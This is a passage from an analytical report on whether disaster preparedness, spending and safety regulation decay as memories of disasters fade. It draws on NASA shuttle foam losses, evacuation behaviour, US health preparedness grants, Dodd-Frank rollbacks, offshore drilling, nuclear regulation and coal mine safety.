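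NASA's original design rules did not allow the shuttle's external fuel tank to shed debris, because the tiles protecting the shuttle from heat were so fragile that a thumbnail could mark them. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged so many tiles that NASA replaced more than 300. Photographs show insulating foam coming off the tank on 65 of the 79 missions with available images, and shuttles returned with an average of 143 dents in their tiles. With each safe landing, engineers and managers worried less, until they treated the foam as a repair job between flights rather than a threat to the crew.

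The largest pieces included several from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam where the tank joined the shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found six losses there before Columbia's last flight:

| Launch | Foam missing from the ramp, in inches | NASA's response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | 19 by 12 | Repaired the tiles, with no record of correcting the cause |
| January 1990 | Part of a larger hole in the tank's foam | Made small holes in nearby foam to release trapped gas |
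| June 1992 | 26 by 10 | Accepted the damage as a flight risk |
| October 1992 | 8 by 4 | Did not notice |
| March 1994 | 3 by 1 | Did not notice |
| October 2002 | 12 by 5 by 4 | Ordered a study, eventually due after Columbia's return |

If NASA managers classified such an event as an "In-Flight Anomaly", someone had to fix the problem, or prove that it did not threaten the shuttle or crew, before the next launch. Managers had given this classification to the three earlier losses they knew about. In October 2002, three months before Columbia launched, a group that reviewed launch photographs recommended the same classification for another loss, but the managers refused.

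Four safe landings were very little evidence that the foam was harmless. If each large piece had a one-in-six chance of destroying the shuttle, all four flights would still land safely 48% of the time.

Schedule and budget pressure probably contributed, along with feeling safer. Managers had a deadline to deliver a part of the International Space Station, and the shuttle program's budget had lost 40% of its purchasing power over a decade, so they had reasons to keep flying even if the foam still worried them.

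Hindsight is another problem. Tinsley writes that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses, but investigators rarely count the near misses that no disaster followed. Without that count, nobody can tell how strong a warning a typical near miss provides. This objection only partly applies to the foam case, because NASA's records show managers accepting the risk before the accident.

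### The reforms after Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven, when hot gas escaped through a joint in a booster rocket. The joint had malfunctioned on earlier flights, and managers at NASA and the booster's manufacturer had come to treat the problem as an acceptable risk. During the investigation, the shuttle program's manager cited the handling of foam damage as an example of good risk management.

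After Challenger, NASA stopped flying shuttles for 32 months and redesigned the joint. It also moved control of the program to headquarters and created a safety office there. The presidential commission that investigated the accident had wanted this office to have direct authority over safety throughout the agency, but NASA did not give it that authority. Each space flight center kept its own safety staff, who reported to the center's director.

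The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that several practices from the time of Challenger "had returned" by the eve of Columbia's loss. It named too little concern about unexpected performance, a silent safety program and schedule pressure. The Board saw "unfortunate similarities" to how NASA managed the shuttle before 1986, though it did not think the management was exactly the same.

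The new joint held up better than the changes in safety practice. Shuttles flew 87 missions between the return to flight and Columbia's loss, and all of them came back. This fits the idea that physical changes last longer than practices that people must keep choosing to follow. However, the safety office never had the authority that the commission recommended, so its weakness in 2003 is evidence of incomplete reform as well as decay.

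### False alarms and later evacuations

A false alarm is a warning that isn't followed by harm. It may also be a near miss, if the harm was avoided only by luck, but residents who return from an unnecessary evacuation often can't tell whether it was. The "cry wolf" hypothesis predicts that they will be slower to leave next time.

*Behavioral Fatigue* cites many reports, from wildfires, hurricanes and mudslides, of people complying less after several false alarms. It also suggests that some of these people may be worn out, since evacuating is exhausting. Evacuating also costs money for fuel, food and lodging, so a family could believe the fourth warning and still be unable to afford to leave again.

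People who have come through earlier hurricanes without major harm are less likely to evacuate, according to research cited in *Social Factors as Modifiers of Hurricane Irene Evacuation Behavior in Beaufort County*. This pattern alone doesn't show that they have become complacent, since people with strong houses on high ground are more likely to come through unharmed and also have less reason to leave.

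One field study looked directly for a cry-wolf effect and did not find one. In 1996, people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran threatened later that year. Dillon reports that Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions about Fran. The study covered a single false alarm, so compliance could still fall after several.

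Driving-simulator studies also conflict. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* reports that some researchers found drivers comply less with a warning system that gives more false alarms, while others found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. Drivers react within seconds, so these studies are only limited evidence about whether a family will leave home when warned.

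How officials word a warning may explain some of the disagreement. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* argues that trust suffers most when people hear an alert as a yes-or-no prediction that keeps failing. It recommends presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, like fire-danger ratings, and cites evidence that openness about uncertainty can preserve credibility. An official who gives a 30% chance of an eruption is not wrong if none occurs, but residents may still think so after a third evacuation.

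### When a near miss raises protection

Real near misses do not always have the effect seen in the experiments. For *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024) surveyed 871 Floridians over five days in 2019, while forecasts showed a Category 5 hurricane heading toward them. Dorian never made landfall in Florida. Several months later, 255 of the same households answered again and reported less worry about flooding than during the threat. Almost anyone would be calmer once a hurricane had gone. The study had no survey from before the threat, so it can't show whether the near miss left people less worried than they had been originally.

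Even a real fall in concern does not necessarily reduce protection. After the 416 Fire burned near homes in southwestern Colorado, residents thought their risk was lower than before, yet their intentions to take nine different precautions increased. Both responses may have been reasonable if the fire had burned off some of the nearby fuel and residents had learned from it what their homes lacked. Some residents probably never acted on their intentions.

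Protection seems to rise most reliably when people can see that somebody else was harmed. This was the case for the dry towns near floods and the companies near hurricanes, and in the experiments a near miss with signs of damage did not reassure people as a harmless one did. The rise may still be brief, since those companies had stopped holding extra cash within two years.

People's prior knowledge should also matter, as the homeowner example suggests. An engineer who knows that one gas leak in 50 causes an explosion will treat each leak as a warning. A worker who has seen 20 leaks and no explosion may take the next leak as further proof that leaks are safe. Telling the worker about another leak will not help much unless the worker also learns how often leaks cause explosions.

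In organizations, a near miss is more likely to lead to action if a rule requires someone to resolve it before work continues. NASA's anomaly procedure was such a rule, but managers could satisfy it by declaring the risk acceptable, as they did in 1992. The people responsible for keeping the shuttle on schedule could also decide that the rule did not apply, as they did in 2002.

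## Do governments keep up preparedness spending after a disaster?

Governments often let preparedness spending fall after a disaster raises it, and some disasters don't raise it at all. US federal grants that help health departments prepare for emergencies jumped after the attacks of 2001 and have since lost more than half their value to cuts and inflation. This decline is much slower than the one in flood insurance, where the rise after a flood disappears within nine years.

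### What voters reward

One explanation for low spending is that preparedness wins no votes. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this with county results from the five US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. They added up what the federal government spent in each county over the three years before each election. Relief is money spent after a disaster, such as payments to farmers for lost crops. Preparedness includes flood control, firefighter training and planning for earthquakes. Their basic equation is:

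$V_{ct} = \alpha + \gamma_c + \eta_t + \beta_1 D_{ct} + \beta_2 R_{ct} + \beta_3 P_{ct} + \beta_4 V_{c,t-1} + u_{ct}$

$V_{ct}$ is the percentage of county $c$ that voted for the president's party in election $t$. $D$, $R$ and $P$ are disaster damage, relief and preparedness, each measured as the logarithm of one plus dollars per person. $\gamma_c$ accounts for permanent features of the county and $\eta_t$ for national conditions that year. The equation therefore tests whether the president's party does better than usual in a county when it has received more money than usual.

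Healy and Malhotra find that relief spending wins votes for the incumbent party. In a version of their model that also accounts for earlier preparedness spending, the coefficient on relief, $\beta_2$, is 0.454, so raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gains the party about 0.77 percentage points. They estimate that one extra vote costs about $27,000 in relief. The coefficient on preparedness spending, $\beta_3$, is −0.136, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

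Preparedness spending appears to save far more than it costs. When spending over two election cycles was 1% higher, damage in the next cycle was 0.105% lower. That 1% cost $6.7 million and prevented about $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. The saving rises to about $15 per dollar when later cycles are included, with an allowance for interest and wear.

The margin of error on the 0.105% estimate implies a first-cycle saving of about $1.60 to $13 per dollar spent. Even the low end would more than repay the cost. The estimate is also an average over projects the government chose to fund, and the best project it turned down might save less.

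The study also found that relief spending rose when a county suffered more damage, while preparedness spending did not change significantly. There was therefore little sign of a county-level spike in preparedness spending that could later decay.

Relief won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals, not when it went to shared purposes such as clearing debris. Voters may therefore be rewarding direct payments, rather than caring only about the aftermath of a disaster. It is unknown whether they would also reward preparedness spending paid to individuals, such as a grant to raise a flood-prone house. There was so little spending of this kind that the margin of error in the estimate of its effect is about twice the size of the effect of relief payments.

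Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, challenge the idea that the public is indifferent to disaster prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and told them that more spending might mean higher taxes. When asked which should have priority, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Counterarguments lowered support for both priorities by similar amounts, and prevention stayed ahead. Respondents also favored hypothetical governors who had spent more on prevention.

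The survey respondents were not a random sample of the population, and their answers did not commit them to spending any money. But Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention, which involved real money, passed as often as other measures.

Both studies could be right if voters like prevention but seldom learn who paid for it. Voters know exactly what they are voting on when they decide a ballot measure, but in a presidential election they may not know that a levee upstream got federal money. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief. In a survey described in Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), people who opposed preparedness spending tended to lack knowledge of its advantages, rather than experience of disasters. If lack of knowledge explains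 their opposition, living through a disaster may do little to raise support for preparing for the next one.

Evidence from France is consistent with the American election results. Morvan and Paty (2023), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, found that prevention plans substantially reduced the damage disasters did to municipal budgets, but voters did not reward mayors for them. Voters' gratitude for relief fades over time. After the Elbe flooded parts of Germany in 2002, the government's response raised the governing party's vote by seven percentage points in affected areas, according to PoliSciData's *Voter Gratitude Persists*. A quarter of the gain remained in 2005 and none in 2009.

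Voters' lack of response can explain why preparedness budgets are small. But the incentive to spend is weak all the time, so it can't explain why a budget would rise sharply and then fall. Following a single budget helps explain that pattern.

### American health grants since 2001

After the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, and the anthrax letters that followed within weeks, Congress greatly expanded a small program of grants that help state and local health departments prepare for emergencies. The expansion came in federal fiscal year 2002, which began that October. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs these grants. A second program, now under the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), helps hospitals prepare.

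The public-health grants peaked at $940 million in that first year and had fallen to $651 million by 2016, according to Homeland Security Today's *States' Public Health Emergency Preparedness Impacted By Budget Cuts*. The hospital grants peaked two years later. The percentages in the table adjust for US consumer price inflation.

| Fiscal year | Public-health grants | Value compared with 2002 | Hospital grants | Value compared with 2004 |
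|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $940 million | 100% | – | – |
| 2004 | – | – | $515 million | 100% |
| 2016 | $651 million | 52% | $255 million | 39% |
| 2020 | $675 million | 50% | – | – |
| 2026 | $735 million | about 43% | $240 million | about 27% |

Among these years, the public-health grants were smallest in dollar terms 14 years after their peak, and they have partly recovered since. After inflation they have not recovered, because the 2026 grants buy less than those of 2016 despite being $84 million larger. CDC's wider preparedness budget, which was $862 million in 2022, had also lost about half its value since 2002, according to PR Newswire's *Nation's Chronic Lack of Investment in Public Health*.

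The early decline varied by state. CDC's *Public Health Preparedness* lists what each state received. Alabama's grant fell by 17% between 2003 and 2004, recovered most of the loss by 2006 and fell again in 2007. Arizona's also dipped in 2004, but by 2006 it was larger than in any earlier year.

When COVID-19 arrived, Congress passed three emergency funding packages within weeks. Trust for America's Health welcomed the money in *New Report Shows Uneven COVID-19 Response Was Years in the Making*, but warned that such short-term funding would not let health departments recruit and keep staff. The organization campaigns for larger public-health budgets, so it has an interest in making this argument, but later events support it. In March 2025 the federal health department announced that it would take back about $11.4 billion of pandemic-era CDC funding. Of this, $8.9 billion came from a program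 that supported laboratories and disease tracking (McKillop, Farberman and Lieberman, 2026, *Ready or Not*). Courts blocked the cancellations only for the states that had sued and the District of Columbia.

The pandemic also raised CDC's regular budget, before inflation. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), CDC's core funding stayed between about $6.5 billion and $8 billion from 2011 to 2021, rose in 2022 and 2023, and was $9.2 billion in 2026. That is 15% above the top of the earlier range, but consumer prices have risen by about 20% since 2021, so inflation has cancelled much or all of the gain.

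For 2026, the president proposed cutting CDC's budget by about half. Congress refused and kept the public-health grants at $735 million. But by May 2026, CDC's workforce was about 28% smaller than at the end of fiscal 2024, according to Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026).

The hospital grants are in more danger. ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026), the agency's budget request for 2027, would end them. According to AABB's *President Trump Proposes Cuts to HHS Funding in 2027 Budget* (2026), the related work would move to CDC's public-health grants, but the same request would reduce funding for state and local preparedness. HFMA, an association of health-care finance managers, reports that a House proposal would keep the hospital program at $70 million.

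### Panic and neglect

Internationally, money and attention rise during an outbreak and fall afterward, a pattern health officials call the cycle of "panic and neglect". Each recent epidemic has led to new rules or institutions, but usually without secure funding. After SARS in 2003, governments revised the International Health Regulations, which require countries to be able to detect and report outbreaks, but created no dedicated fund for this work. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the World Bank set up an emergency financing facility for pandemics, which closed in 2021 while COVID-19 was still spreading.

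The Pandemic Fund, created in response to COVID-19 and hosted by the World Bank, pays for laboratories, disease tracking and health workers in poorer countries. In 2022 the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that preparedness needed about $10.5 billion a year in additional international funding. Donors had pledged $1.4 billion in total when the fund launched that November, and its first round of grants, in July 2023, came to $338 million. Funding therefore fell far short from the start, while the pandemic was still recent. The fund also depends on voluntary pledges, so donors must repeatedly decide whether to contribute.

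Negotiating a treaty can easily take longer than the burst of attention that prompted it. The World Health Assembly adopted the pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the COVID-19 outbreak began, but left a dispute over sharing pathogens, and the vaccines made from them, to a later annex. Countries could not sign the agreement until they had settled the annex, and it will bind only those that ratify it.

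### Why the money falls

The timing of the decline in American grants only partly fits the explanation that attention faded. The grants totaled $651 million in 2016, soon after Ebola reached the United States and in the year that Zika spread there. Officials were also increasingly worried about biological terrorism. These new emergencies evidently did not restore the grants. Congress tends to respond to an outbreak with a separate emergency appropriation that ends when the outbreak does, so the permanent budget can shrink even when attention is high.

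Some of the drop in spending may be harmless, because the first years of a program include purchases that don't need to be repeated soon. The hospital grants, for example, have paid for communications systems and chemical decontamination supplies, according to Scientific American's *Trump Aims to Cut Program Used to Help Hospitals Evacuate during Disasters*. But the grants also pay the salaries of regional coordinators, who run training and respond to events, and those costs recur every year.

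How much of the decline falls into each category is unclear. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the health department does not collect information on whether grant recipients can do what its guidance describes, such as large-scale testing for a new pathogen. Recipients must complete dozens of activities over five years, including exercises, but completing an exercise does not show that a state could cope with an epidemic. The report also found that CDC and ASPR, which managed the two programs jointly from 2012 to 2018, now rely on informal monthly meetings without agendas.

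Competition for money is easier to show. In Healy and Malhotra's figures, federal preparedness spending on natural disasters fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election. The total rose to $3.55 if grants to fire departments, most of which went toward terrorism preparedness, are included. The attacks of 2001 had raised spending on terrorism preparedness while spending on natural disasters shrank. Counting only flood and earthquake money would therefore show decay, even though health grants spiked.

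The 2027 request involves similar choices. It would add $325 million, mostly for a reserve of drug ingredients, and cut $290 million from developing new vaccines and treatments. Part of the dispute is about who should pay. The administration called the hospital program "wasteful and unfocused" and argued that states should fund their own plans. Healthbeat's *White House calls this 9/11-era fund wasteful* (2025) reports that states run by both parties replied that they could not readily replace the money. Such disputes can arise even among people who remember 2001.

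Inflation also erodes preparedness spending. Between 2020 and 2026, Congress raised the public-health grants by 9%, but their value after inflation fell by about 14%. A budget that legislators leave unchanged loses a few percent of its value each year, whereas a flood policy lapses all at once if its owner doesn't renew it. This probably explains much of why preparedness spending falls more slowly than flood coverage. Unlike a household's insurance policy, the grants also have defenders, including the 62 state, local and territorial health departments that receive them and lobby for them.

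Spending on the national stockpile of emergency medicines and equipment has recently held up better. It rose from $980 million in 2025 to $1 billion in 2026, according to ASPR (2026), and the budget request that would end the hospital grants would keep it level. This is possibly because the federal government owns the stockpile, so it can't easily argue that the states should pay for it. Two or three budgets are too few to show that this will last.

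*Municipalities' budgetary response to natural disasters* (Morvan, 2022) found that French municipalities spent more for about ten years after a disaster. The study included 22,972 municipalities that had a disaster between 2000 and 2019. However, it counted all municipal spending, and repairs to roads and buildings could account for much of the increase. The Netherlands is a clearer example of reserving money for prevention. More than 70 years after the flood of 1953, it still pays for flood defenses through a dedicated Delta Fund.

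## Does safety regulation weaken as a disaster recedes?

Safety rules often weaken as a disaster recedes, but legislators seldom repeal them outright. More often they exempt some companies or postpone a deadline, or the regulator loses staff and enforces less. Rules tend to weaken in steps, after elections and lobbying, whereas inflation erodes preparedness budgets every year. Companies' safety efforts can fade much sooner than the rules. In American coal mines, accidents fell after a disaster elsewhere in the state, but the improvement lasted no more than about two years.

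### Three accounts of decline, and the ratchet

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in five stages. A problem exists but few people notice it. An event then alarms the public, which is confident that the government can solve the problem. People learn how much a solution would cost, interest declines, and another problem replaces the first in public attention. The theory doesn't require rules to disappear when attention fades, and Downs thought that agencies and programs set up during the burst of interest usually outlast it.

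The political scientist Thomas Birkland studies focusing events, the sudden, visible harms that put a problem on the political agenda. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, contrasts his view with Downs's. Birkland thinks an event can change institutions and attitudes for the long term if policymakers learn from it, meaning they use new information about why the harm happened. A new law isn't proof of learning, since many laws just send more money to existing programs. Birkland also expects many disasters to change nothing, and a single event is less likely to bring reform than a series.

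John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, makes the most pessimistic prediction. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), he describes a "regulatory sine curve" in financial law. A crisis briefly unites a large, disorganized public behind reform. Once public anger subsides, the industry, which is smaller, richer and better organized, regains its usual influence. Regulators then implement the law half-heartedly and enforce it weakly, and legislators eventually cut it back.

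The economist Robert Higgs proposed a contrasting theory, the ratchet, in the 1980s. Higgs (2009), in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, divides a crisis into phases of normality, expansion, maturity, retrenchment and a new normality. The government gives up some of its new powers during retrenchment but remains larger than it would have been without the crisis. Higgs regards this as a danger to liberty and is writing about government as a whole, so the theory doesn't imply that the surviving rules make anyone safer.

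A partial rollback fits both the sine curve and the ratchet, so telling them apart requires knowing whether the rules end up near the baseline or well above it.

### American bank rules after 2008

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 was the main American response to the 2008 financial crisis. Coffee (2018) follows several of its parts in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*. The table also includes a funding cut from 2025.

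| Part of the 2010 law | What happened to it | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter supervision of banks with at least $50 billion in assets | In 2018 Congress raised the threshold, in stages, to $250 billion | Fewer banks covered |
| Stress tests that banks run on themselves, to see if they could survive a severe recession | In 2018 Congress ended them for banks below $250 billion | Fewer banks covered |
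| The Volcker rule, which restricts banks from trading for their own profit | It took effect in July 2015, and in 2018 Congress exempted banks under $10 billion | Delay, then fewer banks covered |
| Limits on pay that encourages excessive risk | Regulators drafted rules in 2011 and 2016 but adopted neither | Never put into practice |
| A new consumer protection bureau | In 2025 Congress cut the limit on its funding by nearly half | Less capacity to enforce |

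Most of this weakening happened without repeals. The section of the law on bankers' pay is still in the statute, but six agencies had to write the rules for it, and the banks' opposition outlasted the agencies' efforts. Enforcement also changed without any change in the law. Coffee reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, sued few public companies during the first Trump administration and shifted its focus to smaller frauds against individual investors.

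The 2018 law loosened Dodd-Frank less than eight years after it passed, which was fast by historical standards. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which kept ordinary banks out of underwriting securities, survived largely intact for about 50 years, and Congress did not formally repeal it until 1999. Coffee suggests that the crash of 1929 had more vivid villains, whose conduct the 1930s laws clearly addressed. After 2008, few voters understood or cared how large a bank should be before it faced stricter supervision, and banks could argue that looser rules would mean more lending.

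Fading memory is only one possible reason for the 2018 law. Coffee accepts that the $50 billion threshold was probably too low, and legislators of both parties voted to raise it, so part of the change was a correction. The timing also depended on the 2016 election, which gave Republicans control of the presidency and both houses of Congress. Coffee saw no similar return to deregulation in Europe, where the crisis was equally far in the past, so time alone can't explain the American retreat. No single party can win control of the European Union in one election, which makes its rules slower to pass and harder to undo.

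Coffee had pointed out that Congress's 2018 change released banks the size of Countrywide, the largest subprime mortgage lender before the crisis, from the strictest supervision. The change looked riskier after Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023 following a run by its depositors. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that the looser rules and a less assertive style of supervision had contributed. The old rules might not have saved the bank, because rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds, and the Fed's stress tests in those years mostly assumed that rates would fall.

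That July, regulators proposed that large banks hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Work on the proposal had begun long before the bank failed. In March 2026, three federal agencies withdrew it and issued a new one, according to R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026), which favors the change. Regulators had also loosened a separate limit on how much large banks can borrow. According to Campbell's *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function* (2026), the Fed's head of supervision said banks were using the extra room to buy government bonds.

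Even so, the largest banks still take a stress test every year, which the Fed did not routinely require before the crisis. The Fed left their required capital buffers unchanged after the 2026 test while it considered changes to the method (Campbell 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*). In September it voted 6–1 to average each bank's results over two years and to ask for public comment on the test annually (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Coffee judged in 2018 that the remaining rules on trading and capital were clearly better than those before Dodd-Frank, which fits the ratchet at least as well as the sine curve.

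### A century of banking rules

*Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?* (Romano, 2024) tests the ratchet over a much longer period. Romano, a law professor at Yale, counts the words that bind a company, such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited", in federal banking regulations from 1915 to 2015. There were 363 at the start of the Great Depression and 29,288 at the start of the 2008 crisis. The total sometimes fell, most in the late 1990s, but within three years of that low it had passed its earlier peak. Romano concludes that the pattern does not fit Coffee's curve.

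Crises seem to speed up growth in regulation. Romano classifies 25 important banking laws by whether Congress passed them during a financial crisis or within two years of its end. The ten crisis laws contain an average of 1,220 binding words, compared with 339 in the other 15. Regulations also grew faster in the one or two years after a crisis law. But between 1961 and 1976, a period with no financial crisis and only one important banking law, they grew by about 10% a year, nearly as fast as after 2008. Some of the growth would probably have happened without crises.

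Romano offers several reasons why rules persist. Repealing a law is as hard as passing one, and legislators would rather move on to something new. Large companies that have already paid to comply may also come to like a rule because it keeps smaller competitors out.

The word count has a serious weakness as a measure of protection because it doesn't track how many companies the rules cover. When Congress raised the supervision threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion in 2018, about two dozen banks escaped the rules for large banks, though every "must" in those rules could stay in place. An exemption can even add words. Romano acknowledges that the method can't detect lax enforcement directly, and the data end three years before the 2018 law. Coffee and Romano can both be right if the rulebook keeps getting longer while its most demanding parts apply to fewer companies.

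### Offshore drilling after Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, killing 11 workers. Oil leaked from the well for 87 days. The federal government halted deepwater drilling until October and broke up the agency that had both collected oil revenue and policed safety. That autumn it issued emergency drilling standards and required companies to run formal safety programs.

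The most detailed rule wasn't issued until April 2016. It set standards for blowout preventers, the stacks of valves that are supposed to seal a well in an emergency, and required companies to monitor risky wells from shore and have government-approved inspectors check their equipment. In May 2019, the Trump administration revised 68 of the rule's 342 provisions. Among other changes, it dropped the requirement that the government approve inspectors.

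In August 2023, the Biden administration restored some of the requirements that had been dropped. Companies again had to report equipment failures directly to the government, and they had to begin investigating a failure within 90 days instead of 120. Regulation became stricter 13 years after the disaster, which would not be expected if it weakened steadily as memory faded. Each reversal followed a change of president. By November 2025, the second Trump administration was proposing to sell drilling leases off California for the first time since 1984. New leases increase the amount of drilling that inspectors have to cover, though they don't weaken the safety rules.

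The rules could swing like this because they came from an agency, and Congress never passed a comprehensive drilling safety law after the spill. Congress did act after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989. DeLeo and colleagues describe how that spill broke a long deadlock and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which substantially changed how the country prevents and responds to spills. The act gave shipowners until 2015 to stop using single-hulled oil tankers in American waters. Once they had replaced the ships, a later government could not easily undo the safety gain.

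Programs that no law requires are even easier to end. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* describes Project Impact, which FEMA started in 1997 to help communities reduce damage from future disasters. The Bush administration ended it in 2001, the same year supporters credited it with limiting earthquake damage in Seattle. Some members of Congress tried and failed to restore $25 million for it. Birkland thinks it was easy to end partly because it was the FEMA director's initiative rather than a mandate from Congress, and because few local supporters fought for it.

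### Nuclear safety after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, ordered changes to equipment, operator training and emergency planning. Before the end of the year, the power companies founded their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which still inspects American plants 47 years later.

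Teams that include staff from other companies visit each plant about every two years, and INPO rates the plant. The ratings are confidential, but chief executives see how their plants compare with others, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs. The companies have a reason to support this arrangement even as memories of 1979 fade, because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the NRC against all of them.

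Plants had far fewer unplanned shutdowns by the 2000s than in 1980, but INPO was not the only reason. The NRC had also become stricter. Research cited in *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) found that nuclear plants ran more safely and more efficiently after states opened their electricity markets to competition.

An inspection body can also survive but still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost through the reactor vessel's lid. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed. The NRC had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001 but let it run until February 2002.

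The government's side of the system has come under more pressure than the industry's. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and to decide on new reactors faster. The administration wanted more electricity and blamed the NRC for the small number of new plants. The order came 46 years after the accident, so it is hard to treat it as the end of a spike that began in 1979.

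The oil industry's version of INPO has less power. The presidential commission on Deepwater Horizon recommended a similar safety institute, independent of the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobbying group. Instead, the API set up the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organization in 2011.

### Japan and Germany after Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and from September 2013 to August 2015 it ran none of them. In 2012 it set up a more independent regulator, which issued much stricter standards in July 2013 and applied them to existing plants. Only 14 reactors had restarted by the end of 2024.

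Japan's nuclear regulator has been strict. It relaxed the deadline for building counterterrorism facilities once, in 2015, but refused when power companies asked for more time in 2019. A reactor at the Sendai plant had to shut down in March 2020 because its facility wasn't ready. In November 2024, the regulator rejected a restart for the first time, at the Tsuruga plant, because there might be an active fault under the reactor.

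Japan's plan to use less nuclear power did not last as well. In 2012, the government aimed to end nuclear power by the 2030s, and a new law limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one extension of up to 20. The next government dropped the aim within two years. A 2023 law lets reactors run past 60 years by not counting some of the time they spent shut down. In February 2025, the government removed the goal of depending on nuclear power as little as possible from its energy plan. Climate targets and higher fuel prices after Russia invaded Ukraine gave the government reasons for this unrelated to forgetting Fukushima.

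Germany went further after the 2011 Fukushima accident, phasing out nuclear power entirely, and did not reverse the decision. In 2010, Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of the country's reactors by an average of 12 years. Days after the accident, it ordered the oldest ones to shut down. That summer, a new law closed eight reactors permanently and required the other nine to close by the end of 2022. The government later delayed the last three closures to April 15, 2023, because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

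Germany and Japan differed in ways that make this an imperfect comparison of two kinds of policy. Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement long before 2011 and had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, so Fukushima returned it to an earlier course. It can also trade electricity with its neighbors, while Japan's grid has no connection to another country. Germany's closures are difficult to reverse because the owners have been dismantling the plants. But the closures may not have made Germans safer overall, because replacing nuclear power with coal causes deaths from air pollution.

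### Coal mines after a disaster in the same state

American coal mine safety law appears to have tightened after disasters without loosening again as they receded. An explosion killed more than 100 miners in 1951, and Congress passed a safety law in 1952. Another killed 78 in 1968, and a stricter law followed in 1969. Congress strengthened the rules in 1977, five years after 91 people died in a fire at a silver mine, and again in 2006, a year with two coal mine disasters. Federal inspectors must now visit every underground mine at least four times a year. The death rate among coal miners is about 4% of what it was in 1900, although better technology accounts for some of the decline.

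Written rules show little about how carefully a mine operates from month to month. Gowrisankaran and colleagues measure this care more directly, using quarterly records of output, accidents and inspections at American underground coal mines from 2000 to 2014. Five disasters in that period each killed at least five people. The event study excludes the mines where the disasters happened and compares other mines in the same state as a disaster with mines elsewhere.

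| Other mines in the state, second year after a disaster | Change |
|---|---|
| Coal produced per hour worked | −11% |
| Accidents without death or permanent disability | −18% |
| Deaths per hour worked | −80% |
| Federal inspections | No significant change |

Minor accidents provide the most reliable evidence of greater safety. They began to fall significantly in the third quarter after a disaster, with no sign of a fall beforehand. The figure for deaths is doubtful because the death rate was already significantly low in three of the eight quarters before a disaster. Deaths are also so rare that a few more or fewer can change the rate greatly.

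Mines seem to have slowed down and supervised work more closely. The number of managers in a state's coal industry rose by more than 40% in the second year. Inspections had not increased, so the mines were probably reacting to something else, such as public anger or fear that courts would treat the next accident as negligence. Google searches for "mining accident" rose most in the states where the disasters happened.

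More than two years after a disaster, there was no longer a significant difference in any type of accident. Output per hour may have stayed lower, but the evidence for this is weak. The increase in safety was much shorter than the nine-year rise in flood insurance, even though the safety laws remained in force. These estimates depend on only five disasters, and a comparison between states can't show whether the 2006 law had a lasting national effect.

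A death at a mine has a different effect from a disaster nearby. Inspections of that mine rose by 31% in the year after the death, and minor accidents there fell by 14% in the second year, with no significant change in output. The regulator can send its inspectors to one mine, but it would need more money from Congress to inspect a whole state more often.

The mines may have had good reason to let their safety efforts fall back. Gowrisankaran and colleagues estimate that the lost output cost $4.84 per hour worked, while the safety gain was worth $1.93. But $1.69 of that gain comes from the doubtful fall in deaths, so the true gain could be much smaller. They also note that their calculation doesn't rule out cheaper ways of preventing accidents that the mines may not have tried.

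### Disasters that led to no new rules

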